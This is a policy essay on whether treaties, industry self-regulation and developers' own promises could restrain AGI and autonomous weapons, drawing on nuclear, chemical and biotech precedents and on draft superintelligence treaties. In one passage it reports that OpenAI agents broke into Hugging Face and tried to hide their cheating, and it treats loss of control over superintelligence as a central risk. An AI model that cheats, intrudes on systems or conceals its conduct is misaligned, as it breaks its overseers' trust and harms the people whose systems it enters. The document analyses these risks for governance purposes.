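AI developers could look to biology for an example of scientists restraining themselves. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg publicly asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. The group feared that altered bacteria might escape and spread disease. As far as anyone knows, researchers observed the pause. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that matched the estimated risk. Some experiments would require sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, and they agreed to keep postponing the most dangerous ones.

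The agreement depended on goodwill only until 1976, when the National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research agency, issued guidelines based on it. A laboratory that broke them could lose its grants. Nearly all the researchers worked at universities or public institutes, and the biotechnology industry barely existed. Berg later warned that once company scientists dominated a field, it would be too late for this approach. AI had probably passed that point by 2017, and no funding agency has similar power over developers that raise billions from investors.

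The biologists also had an easier task. They could name the experiments they wanted to stop, they stopped for only about eight months, and they had a technical way to make the work safer. The feared diseases never appeared, so the agency soon relaxed its guidelines. The episode shows that competing scientists can pause together at an early stage, but it offers little evidence about whether they would give up something valuable for years.

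### Nuclear plants and chemical companies

Two industries provide better evidence about companies, because each set up its own safety scheme after a disaster. American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania. Canadian chemical companies started Responsible Care in 1985, soon after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. The main American chemical trade association adopted it in 1988.

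INPO inspects and rates each nuclear plant about every two years, using teams that include experienced staff from other companies. Chief executives learn one another's ratings at a private meeting, and a bad rating can raise a plant's insurance costs. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government agency, stands behind this system and can close a plant.

Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, shows why the regulator mattered. INPO had criticised the plant for years with little effect. In 1987 the regulator ordered it to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then put pressure on the owner's board, and the company's top executives left. Joseph Rees, who wrote a book about INPO, credited it with real improvements in safety but thought it needed the regulator's power to back it up.

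Responsible Care asked its members to adopt principles and codes of practice on pollution, accidents and other risks. For many years it had no outside inspections and no real penalties. Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared the emissions of American chemical plants over about a decade and found that members improved more slowly than non-members. A company could apparently join for the sake of its reputation and carry on as before. The American association later required its members to obtain outside certification.

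People who study self-regulation generally judge INPO the more successful scheme. The regulator explains much of this, but not all, since chemical companies also had government regulators. But INPO inspected its members and could turn to an agency with the power to close their plants, whereas Responsible Care at first did not collect the evidence a regulator would have needed. INPO's members also had less to fear from cooperating, because most were regional monopolies that could not take one another's customers. All of them expected another serious accident to threaten every reactor in the country. In Askell and colleagues' terms, a company had little to gain by being careless, and its carelessness could do great harm to the whole industry.

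Like the nuclear companies, the leading AI developers are few, and an accident at one could bring restrictions on all. But they compete for the same customers, as chemical companies do, and guard their methods. The White House accord of September 2026 includes some of INPO's features, such as outside audits and regular meetings, but gives no agency the power to shut down a developer that fails an audit.

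### From the Baruch Plan to nuclear inspections

In June 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, its representative Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan for international control of atomic energy. An international authority would own or manage uranium mines and all dangerous nuclear plants. American advisers had concluded that inspections alone would not work, because the early stages of civilian and military production were nearly identical. Baruch added that no country should be able to veto its own punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was running.

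The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first, and would not give up its own veto. It was also developing a bomb, which it tested in 1949. Under the American timetable, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to outsiders while the United States was still armed. Under the Soviet timetable, the United States would have disarmed before anyone could check on the Soviet Union. The American plan won ten votes in the UN Atomic Energy Commission, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it was never adopted. It failed because neither side would take the first risk, even though agreement depended mainly on two countries and everyone had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima.

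Nuclear control made more progress when the leading powers had to give up less. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons could keep them for the time being. The other members promised not to acquire any, accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. Many things helped limit the spread, including American security guarantees, but the inspections made it easier for countries to believe that their neighbours weren't acquiring weapons either.

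Wasil and colleagues describe the limits of the IAEA system. An Iranian opposition group revealed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and IAEA inspectors confirmed the violations afterwards. The agency can't punish anyone and reports to the UN Security Council, where the veto that Baruch wanted to remove still applies. Countries with advanced nuclear technology hold 13 of the 35 seats on the IAEA's board, which gives the strongest states a reason to take part.

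The United States and Russia built the most thorough inspections for their own arsenals. Under the first START treaty, inspectors from each country could monitor certain facilities in the other around the clock. Russia halted inspections under New START in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later, citing Western support for Ukraine. The treaty expired in February 2026. It had only two parties, and they had decades of practice counting missiles and bombers. Even an agreement that meets most of the four conditions can fail when relations between its members deteriorate.

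Inspectors could count AI chips much as they count nuclear material, but the political bargain behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty is harder to copy. That treaty succeeded partly because it let the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons. An AI treaty that let the leading countries keep developing AGI would not slow the most dangerous race. One that stopped them would be closer to the Baruch Plan and would raise the same dispute over which side must act first.

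### How many arms agreements have any oversight?

Wan and colleagues tried to measure this with a database at Uppsala University in Sweden. They sorted 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 into four groups: those with independent verification, those in which states report on themselves, those that only let members raise concerns, and those with no oversight. The last group was the largest, with nearly 40% of the agreements. They counted 17 agreements with independent verification from the 1990s, none from the 2000s and only two from the 2010s, including New START.

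These numbers are rough. Wan and colleagues did the work during a two-day research event in April 2026 and do not explain how they classified doubtful cases. Despite the article's title, its data go back two centuries, to before states used modern inspections, which may raise the share of agreements without oversight. Other counts differ. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification since the Second World War but only two major non-nuclear ones, the chemical weapons convention and an abandoned treaty on conventional forces in Europe.

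The 40% figure also describes only what states wrote into their agreements, not whether they kept them. States have generally respected the ban on blinding lasers, while the Soviet Union broke the ban on biological weapons, and neither ban provides for inspections. Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons can fairly cite the figure as evidence that governments often accept rules before anyone has worked out how to check compliance.

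Wan and colleagues think states build inspection systems when they are highly vulnerable to one another and also trust one another. The vulnerability is easy to see in the nuclear cases, but the trust is less obvious. The United States and the Soviet Union began inspecting each other's missiles in the 1980s while still adversaries, and states that fully trusted each other would hardly need inspectors. The shortage of new inspected agreements since the 1990s is especially serious for an AGI treaty, because a government would take a very large risk by stopping AGI development without knowing whether its rivals had stopped too.

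## Could a weapons-style treaty govern AGI development?

Researchers have drafted several treaties that would restrict AGI. Such a treaty would depend on fewer countries than a ban on autonomous weapons, and inspectors could count chips to help verify compliance. But it would require the United States and China to hold back a technology that both expect to bring wealth and power, and in late 2026 neither government was proposing to do so.

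Most of the draft treaties are about artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far beyond human ability. They also matter for AGI, because an AGI that could do AI research might soon help build a superintelligence. The drafters therefore want to stop development early, and some of their limits would prevent AGI as well.

### A statement, a bill and a compact

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had hosted both the weapons letter and the Asilomar Principles, organised a Statement on Superintelligence. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers will build it "safely and controllably", and strong public support. Tens of thousands of people signed. Supporters include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump (Bloomberg Government, *Prince Harry,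 Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025).

The weapons letter set no conditions for lifting its ban, so the 2025 signatories were asking for a less permanent one. But their conditions would be hard to apply because the statement doesn't specify who would judge whether a consensus existed, how many dissenting scientists could prevent one, or which country's public would have to agree.

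In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a US bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit their plans before starting work and get approval before releasing a system to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Although the bill is national legislation, it would also direct the government to seek international agreements banning superintelligence worldwide.

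Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, wrote that the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. In November, Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

Britain has proposed something milder. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, in a statement published by his office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The topics resemble those of the Asilomar Principles, but the signatories would be governments. The G20 includes the United States and China, but it works by consensus and its declarations are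 not legally binding. According to Business Quarter, Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, so Britain may ask others to accept rules it has not yet put into its own law.

### What the most detailed draft would ban

The draft treaty *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrowed principles from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues, all at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote the fullest version so far, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The institute's leaders argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. The four writers accept sacrifices that people who see a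 smaller danger might reject, but they argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify the agreement.

Their draft defines ASI as AI that could plan and successfully carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could test for that safely, so the working rules limit the number of operations a developer may use in training:

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
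| From 10²² to 10²⁴ | Advance report, approved methods only, and written consent from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine |
| More than 10²³ spent on retraining an existing model | Banned |

Developers have already trained models above the upper limit. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous. People could keep using existing models but could not substantially improve them.

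Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a declared and monitored facility. They would still own the chips and could run permitted services on them. The threshold of 16 follows from the training limits. If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, which is optimistic, 16 chips would reach 10²² operations in about a week but need two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with 16 unmonitored chips could therefore break the reporting rule quite easily, but a banned training run would be very slow.

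The draft would also ban some research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by two-thirds each year as algorithms improve. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need about 1.2 × 10²² after four years, and a few months later developers could train it without telling anyone. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress.

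The agreement would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, that spreads training over scattered sites, or that improves AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery, would stay legal as long as it did not advance general abilities. This distinction would be hard to enforce, since a training method invented for chemistry may work just as well for everything else. Restricting research has a precedent in American law, which has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret by default since 1946, but far more people understand machine learning than understood bomb design. The draft's estimates range from about 5,000 researchers at the top AI companies to millions of people with basic technical knowledge.

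### A treaty run by two governments

An Executive Council would govern the agreement. Its first members would be the United States and China, and it would act only when both agreed. A technical body would track chips, approve methods and propose new limits, and either country could veto its decisions. The technical body's director could tighten a limit in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

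This is a consensus rule like the one in Geneva, with two governments instead of 128. It would make quick decisions more likely, but other countries would have to accept rules they had no vote on, enforced partly by American and Chinese inspectors. India and France, for example, might refuse. Scher and colleagues expect most countries to join anyway, partly because those that join could buy AI chips. Their proposal would also let the Council add members with particular influence over AI. Taiwan, which makes most of the chips and is claimed by China as its territory, could accept the rules through a separate arrangement, as it already does for nuclear inspections.

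The two vetoes would also let China and the United States each block surprise inspections of suspected sites on its own territory, because these inspections would need the whole Council's consent. Inspections of declared sites would not need a vote, and both governments would use their own spies and receive all the technical body's data. The veto would matter most for secret data centres, which are also the hardest to find.

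### What happens to countries that stay out

Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chip-making equipment to non-members, but non-members could still rent computing power in monitored data centres. If a country tried to build ASI, members would start with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, any member could take "protective actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. That member would have to explain its action publicly, limit harm to civilians where practicable and stop once the threat had ended. The other members would promise not to retaliate. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters, and it could still face an attack afterwards.

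No CCW protocol contains anything like this. Scher and colleagues base it on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article applies "if an armed attack occurs", and a training run is not an armed attack on any ordinary reading. Members' promises to one another would also not bind the country under attack. In the draft, Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. They also concede that sanctions did not stop North Korea from pursuing nuclear weapons after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

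The argument for the clause is that governments would probably use force anyway if they thought a rival was about to endanger everyone, and that written rules make miscalculation less likely. That is reasonable if superintelligence is as dangerous as the drafters believe. If it isn't, the treaty would encourage governments to bomb data centres over research that might have been harmless. The threat of force would also be much less believable against a nuclear power such as Russia than against a small country.

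### A looser alternative

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute proposed a different design in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He would cap training at 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the limit in the other draft, and also cap how fast a finished system may run. Developers would need licences and would be strictly liable for harm from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Companies could keep building powerful tools that lack that combination.

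Koopmanschap and Barten compared the enforcement measures in eight proposals, including these two. Both have a register of chips, approval before large training runs and a way to shut chips down remotely. Only Scher and colleagues would gather chips into monitored facilities. Aguirre puts more weight on cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and includes none of the listed methods for finding hidden data centres.

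That gap is less serious under a higher cap. Even 100,000 H100s working at 40% of capacity would need about nine months to perform 10²⁷ operations, and a site of that size is hard to hide. But if algorithms keep improving threefold each year, a thousandfold difference in the cap equals a little over six years of progress. Aguirre's limit would therefore leave much more room for useful AI, and for AI that the other drafters consider too dangerous to build.

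### Where would the line go?

Negotiators in Geneva struggled to define an autonomous weapon, and AGI would be harder to define because it is a general ability rather than a kind of object. A model that can help a doctor choose a treatment may also help a terrorist choose a pathogen.

The American bill shows how easily a definition can broaden. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, applies "superintelligence" to systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which is close to the usual meaning of AGI. The bill also bans "precursor" traits, such as the ability to deceive humans, to modify one's own functions or to help design biological weapons. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objected that, by the sponsors' account, AI already in use has these traits.

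The objection is strong. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they tried to hide their cheating, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The sponsors could reply that they want to stop this kind of behaviour. But a rule that already covers popular products will meet much more resistance than one that covers only future systems, and Casar himself said the bill would not pause all AI.

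A compute threshold is the main answer to the problem of definition. Scher and colleagues would prefer to restrict dangerous abilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. A developer can, however, estimate the number of training operations in advance. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons without having to settle which warheads were too dangerous.

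A limit on training compute may still be a poor guide to danger. Some newer models do better because they use more computing power while answering a question, which a training limit doesn't restrict. Scher and Thiergart accept that governments may eventually have to regulate the running of models too, which would be harder because inspectors would have to know about and monitor every copy. A compute limit gives a treaty a clear rule, but someone must have the authority to change it often. Under the two-member Council, either government could refuse to make an emergency change permanent.

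### The law of war gives little help

Campaigners against autonomous weapons could start from international humanitarian law, which armies already accept. That law has almost no bearing on a company that trains a model in peacetime, because the company isn't attacking anyone. A protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) might govern an AGI that selected targets in a war, but it would be poorly suited to regulating research in California or Hangzhou.

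States can make new law for new dangers, however. The Non-Proliferation Treaty applies to peaceful nuclear industry, and the bans on chemical and biological weapons cover development as well as use. Scher and colleagues modelled their preamble on the Non-Proliferation Treaty's and their surprise inspections on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention. They also cite the ban on blinding lasers as a precedent for acting early, but note that its wording would not stop a country from testing such a weapon or making one by accident. They wanted a stricter rule because humanity might not survive a single accident with ASI.

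An AGI treaty is still possible without help from humanitarian law, although its supporters would lose one forum and one argument. Opponents of landmines could show governments photographs of the victims, but supporters of an AGI treaty would have to persuade them with forecasts of a disaster that has never happened.

### A ban on something people want

Unlike landmines, advanced AI promises civilian benefits. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, called a ban on AI advances "a profound mistake" because more capable systems could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. A weapon is easier to ban when people are ashamed to own it. Few would be ashamed of an AI system that discovers drugs, so a ban on AI would be harder to establish.

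The drafters reply that most of the benefits could continue, because their agreement lets today's models keep running and makes room for specialised medical and scientific AI. This answers only part of the objection, since future general-purpose models might bring benefits that neither today's models nor specialised AI could. Scher and colleagues admit that their plan would give up some of these benefits, as well as the American lead in AI.

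Fear of losing control might partly replace the shame that earlier campaigns relied on. Unlike the shame attached to mustard gas, this fear is compatible with admiring the technology. The July break-ins involved more than a thousand agents, and several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the Sanders bill. One of them, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Cappelletti also quoted a Google DeepMind engineer who thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome on the current path.

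But the fear supports a temporary pause better than a permanent ban. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) opposed the bill as a permanent, unilateral ban, but thought the world might need a pause, perhaps for years, until people understood regulation and safety better. Someone with that view would prefer the conditions in the 2025 statement. Under the Scher draft, governments might lift the restrictions once researchers had a record of solving safety problems over several years.

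### States would have to bind companies

A treaty binds governments, but companies build most advanced AI, so governments would have to enforce the treaty on them, as they regularly enforce rules in other industries. After joining the Chemical Weapons Convention, the United States passed a law in 1998 that required American companies to comply with it. The US government also keeps two resident safety inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. To enforce an AGI treaty, a government would need the power to license training, enter data centres and punish violations, and it might have to compensate owners for chips it confiscated. Amodei's proposed legislation would create some of these powers, although he does not want a ban.

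An AGI treaty is easier in one respect than a weapons ban, which requires a government to restrain its own army. But governments also want AI for their armies and intelligence agencies. The draft treaty would allow less intrusive inspections at sensitive sites, so a rival might suspect that the forbidden work had moved there.

Timing is a harder problem. Casar said that some people in the technology industry opposed a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. They have a point, since Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, it would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. Yet China has little reason to trust an agreement that Congress has not made enforceable. Each country could pass a law that takes effect only when the other's does, so that both could prepare and neither would have to go first.

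### Why a state might cheat anyway

An army that secretly kept autonomous drones might win some battles, but a state that secretly built a superintelligence and controlled it might become too powerful for anyone to punish. President Trump described the attraction at the United Nations in September 2026 when he said "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

A government that cheats might not control what it builds, and would then lose along with everyone else. How much this deters cheating depends on how likely the government thinks disaster is and how much it values winning. Suppose it values keeping the agreement at 1, winning safely at 2 and a disaster at 0, and expects to win if nobody catches it. If it puts the chance of disaster at 10%, cheating has an expected value of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so it cheats. Fear of disaster alone would make it comply only if it put the chance above 50%. A 10% risk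 of extinction may therefore be a very good reason to sign a treaty without being enough to make an ambitious government comply with it.

Inspections would help. Suppose inspectors catch a cheater in time with probability d, and sanctions then cut its payoff to 0.5. Cheating is worth 1.8(1 − d) + 0.5d, which falls below 1 when d is above about 62%. The values are invented, but they show that the more a government fears disaster, the less often inspectors need to succeed. At a 30% risk, undetected cheating is worth 1.4, and a detection rate of about 45% is enough to bring the value of cheating below 1.

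For a treaty to hold, rival governments must all fear losing control of superintelligence. A government that believes it can keep control, and thinks its rival is exaggerating the danger to slow it down, has a strong reason to cheat. Convincing evidence of the danger, accepted by both the US and Chinese governments, might therefore help a treaty as much as better cameras in data centres.

### Where AGI suits a treaty better than weapons do

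Autonomous weapons have spread too widely for a few governments to contain, but most of the leading AI developers are in the United States and China. Scher and colleagues think an agreement between those two countries alone would hold for perhaps a couple of years before a developer elsewhere caught up. That would give the two governments time to bring in other countries.

AI chips and large data centres are easier to track than a drone's software. Members of an AGI treaty could also reward those who join with access to chips, whereas an army gains little from a weapons ban except the restraint of others.

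Timing may also help, because nobody depends on a superintelligence yet, while armies have already used autonomous weapons in war and learned to rely on them. But the Baruch Plan showed that a country that expects to get a weapon soon may be as reluctant to accept a ban as one that already has it.

These advantages will probably shrink. China is building its own supply of AI chips, better algorithms are reducing the computing power a violator needs, and governments may hide data centres once they see them as military assets. Scher and Thiergart point out that export controls keep chips in fewer countries and so reduce the number of governments a treaty needs. But the controls also give China a reason to become independent of foreign suppliers, which would make chips harder to track later.

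### What Washington and Beijing want

The American government opposes international control of AI. In his September speech at the UN, Trump again rejected a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot" and would stay ahead. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had told the India summit in February that the administration totally rejected global governance of AI. The White House has accepted narrower measures, including the voluntary accord with AI companies and the hotline with China.

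Trump gave that speech in the week of President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. Sanders urged him to discuss a ban on superintelligence with Xi, and Representative Ro Khanna asked for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards". Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that technology executives were also calling on the UN to act.

China's official position is more favorable to international rules, though not to a halt. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative called for keeping AI under human control and giving the United Nations a larger role. In July 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, likely to be based in Shanghai. Both proposals combine safety with wider access to the technology, especially for developing countries, and neither includes a limit on training.

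The Scher draft contains the beginnings of a bargain between these positions. Members could normally buy AI chips from one another, so China could buy hardware that American export controls now restrict. The United States would have to give up those controls and its lead in return for evidence that China had stopped too. A government that thinks it is ahead is unlikely to accept this unless it becomes much more afraid of AGI itself.

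Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt, and outlined a slower route. The two governments would begin by issuing joint declarations and tracking chips, then exchange confidential information about powerful systems and notify each other before major training runs. Limits would come only after inspectors had tested their methods. The hotline and Britain's compact would both fit into the early stages, and neither would require any developer to stop.

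## Could developers' own promises restrain autonomous weapons?

No army is publicly known to have given up an autonomous weapon because a developer refused to help build it. But refusals have delayed armed forces and cost them money. Two refusals, by Google in 2018 and Anthropic in 2026, show what developers' promises depend on.

### From a petition to a pledge

In the text reproduced by Stop Killer Robots, the researchers who called for a ban in 2015 wrote that most AI researchers have no interest in building AI weapons, just as most chemists and biologists have no interest in building chemical or biological ones. They also feared that others would "tarnish their field" and provoke a public backlash against AI. They are probably right about most researchers, but a weapons programme doesn't need most of them. The secret Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people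 while biologists elsewhere broadly supported the ban on such weapons.

In the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018), signatories promised not to take part in or support the "development, manufacture, trade, or use" of such weapons, whereas the 2015 letter had not committed its signatories to refuse any work. According to DSIAC's *Elon Musk, Google DeepMind Founders, and Others Sign Pledge* (2018), the pledge was the first time the people involved had individually promised not to develop the technology.

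More than 160 companies and organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed the pledge when the Future of Life Institute announced it in Stockholm on 18 July 2018. The organisations included Google DeepMind, University College London and the robot maker Clearpath, and the individuals included Demis Hassabis, Elon Musk, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio (Future of Life Institute, 2018). Jeff Dean, then head of AI research at Google, also signed, according to Open Forum's *Tech leaders sign global pledge against autonomous weapons*. The number of signatories has since passed 5,200.

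The pledge covers only autonomous weapons, so a signatory could still write software that finds targets for a person to approve. It is less clear whether renting computing power to an army counts as "support" for the weapons the army designs with it. Nobody checks whether signatories keep the pledge, and there is no penalty for breaking it. The signatories also called on governments for "strong international norms, regulations and laws", and said they were holding themselves to a high standard because these did not yet exist.

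### Google's seven years without weapons

Project Maven, which the US Defense Department started in April 2017, used AI to pick out people and vehicles in drone video. Google's part in it became public in March 2018. Google said its software only flagged images for people to review, but several thousand employees signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, which began, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." About a dozen employees resigned.

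In June 2018 Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it ran out the next year. A few days later Pichai published AI principles in which Google promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons whose principal purpose was to injure people, or for surveillance that violated international norms. Google said it would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. The principles went further than the July pledge because they covered weapons controlled by people as well as autonomous ones. That October Google dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would comply with the principles.

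But Maven continued without Google. Palantir, a data company that wanted military work, became the project's best-known contractor, and by 2025 the Pentagon had raised the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract to about $1.3 billion. The protest changed who did the work, and perhaps how quickly, but it didn't stop the Pentagon from getting the system.

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list of things it would not build with AI from its principles. In a company blog post, Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, cited a global competition for leadership in AI. They argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that supports national security. In the revised principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law, but does not mention weapons.

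The company's argument has some force. If an authoritarian state is going to build AI weapons anyway, a refusal by Google may only weaken the democracies. But the same argument was available in 2018, and Google still thought the principles worth having. No law or contract required Google to keep them, so it could drop them without asking anyone outside the company. Google DeepMind is still listed as a signatory of the 2018 pledge. The new principles don't contradict it, because Google could build many weapons that are not autonomous.

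### What Anthropic would not allow

Anthropic's limits were in its terms of use rather than a public statement of principles. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, set out the history, most of it undisputed. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The terms for military users were looser than those for the public and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. They always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

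The Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) at first accepted these terms. It vetted Anthropic for 18 months, gave it top-secret clearance, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every AI contract include the words "any lawful use".

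The company had different reasons for the two limits. Amodei argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written for. On weapons, he argued that Claude could not yet do the job reliably and that a mistake could have grave consequences. This argument is much narrower than the 2018 pledge, whose signatories said a machine should never decide to take a human life. A company that objects only because its model is unreliable may agree to the work once the model improves.

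Anthropic also had little power to enforce either limit. It could not see what the department asked Claude to do, and could not change or shut down a model the department was already running. Like the treaty inspectors discussed earlier, it would have struggled to tell whether a machine or a person had chosen a target.

### The February ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an account that the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that the department had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act,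 a 1950 law that lets the government direct private production, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the access requested. He had offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

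On the afternoon of 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments that depended on it six months to do so. Hegseth then announced the designation and declared that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the armed forces. He made formal determinations on 3 March, and the department gave its units 180 days to remove Claude. In court the Justice Department retreated from Hegseth's broadest claim and conceded that contractors could still use Claude for other customers, as *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* records.

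### What other developers accepted

Within hours of the ban, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. Sam Altman said it included the same two limits, but the wording OpenAI published was weaker. It allowed the models to be used for all lawful purposes, and it ruled out using them to direct autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy required human control. OpenAI also argued that supplying its models through the cloud would keep anyone from building them into a weapon, and said its own safety software would run alongside them.

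Amodei dismissed this software as "safety theater" in a leaked message to staff. He was criticising a competitor that had just taken his customer, but OpenAI's wording does leave most of the decision to the government. The department's directive of January 2023 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not ban autonomous weapons, and a secretary of war can revise it. If the department relaxed its policy, OpenAI's limit would relax too, unless another law prevented it.

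Musk's company xAI had reportedly accepted the "all lawful uses" standard a few days earlier. Musk had signed the 2018 pledge as an individual. Accepting the standard doesn't necessarily break the pledge, since the department might never use xAI's models in an autonomous weapon, but xAI gave up its contractual right to object if it does.

### Two designations and two rulings

Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in different courts on 9 March.

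| | Section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk defined in the law** | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" an information-technology product |
| **Court** | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| **Ruling** | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the government, 25 September, by two judges to one |
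| **Latest position** | Court set the designation aside | Exclusion in force, with a request for rehearing pending on 20 November |

In California, Judge Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. She relied partly on the timing. The department had worked under the same restrictions without raising a security concern, and Hegseth threatened the designation only after the dispute reached the press. On 4 March, a day after the formal determination, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote to Amodei about a new contract, saying "we are very close here". Lin did not think anyone would write that to a suspected saboteur. She also noted that Hegseth had proposed treating Anthropic as essential to national security a few days before calling it a threat.

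The appeals court read the same events differently. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas concluded that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. In a passage quoted in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without suffering for it, and that the department acted against the company only when negotiations failed.

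Katsas also held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. Anthropic shapes what Claude will do by training each new version, and Katsas found that this was enough to count as manipulation. The company's lack of a "kill switch" did not help its case, because the department would need newer models and could not keep using one "trapped in amber", a phrase quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

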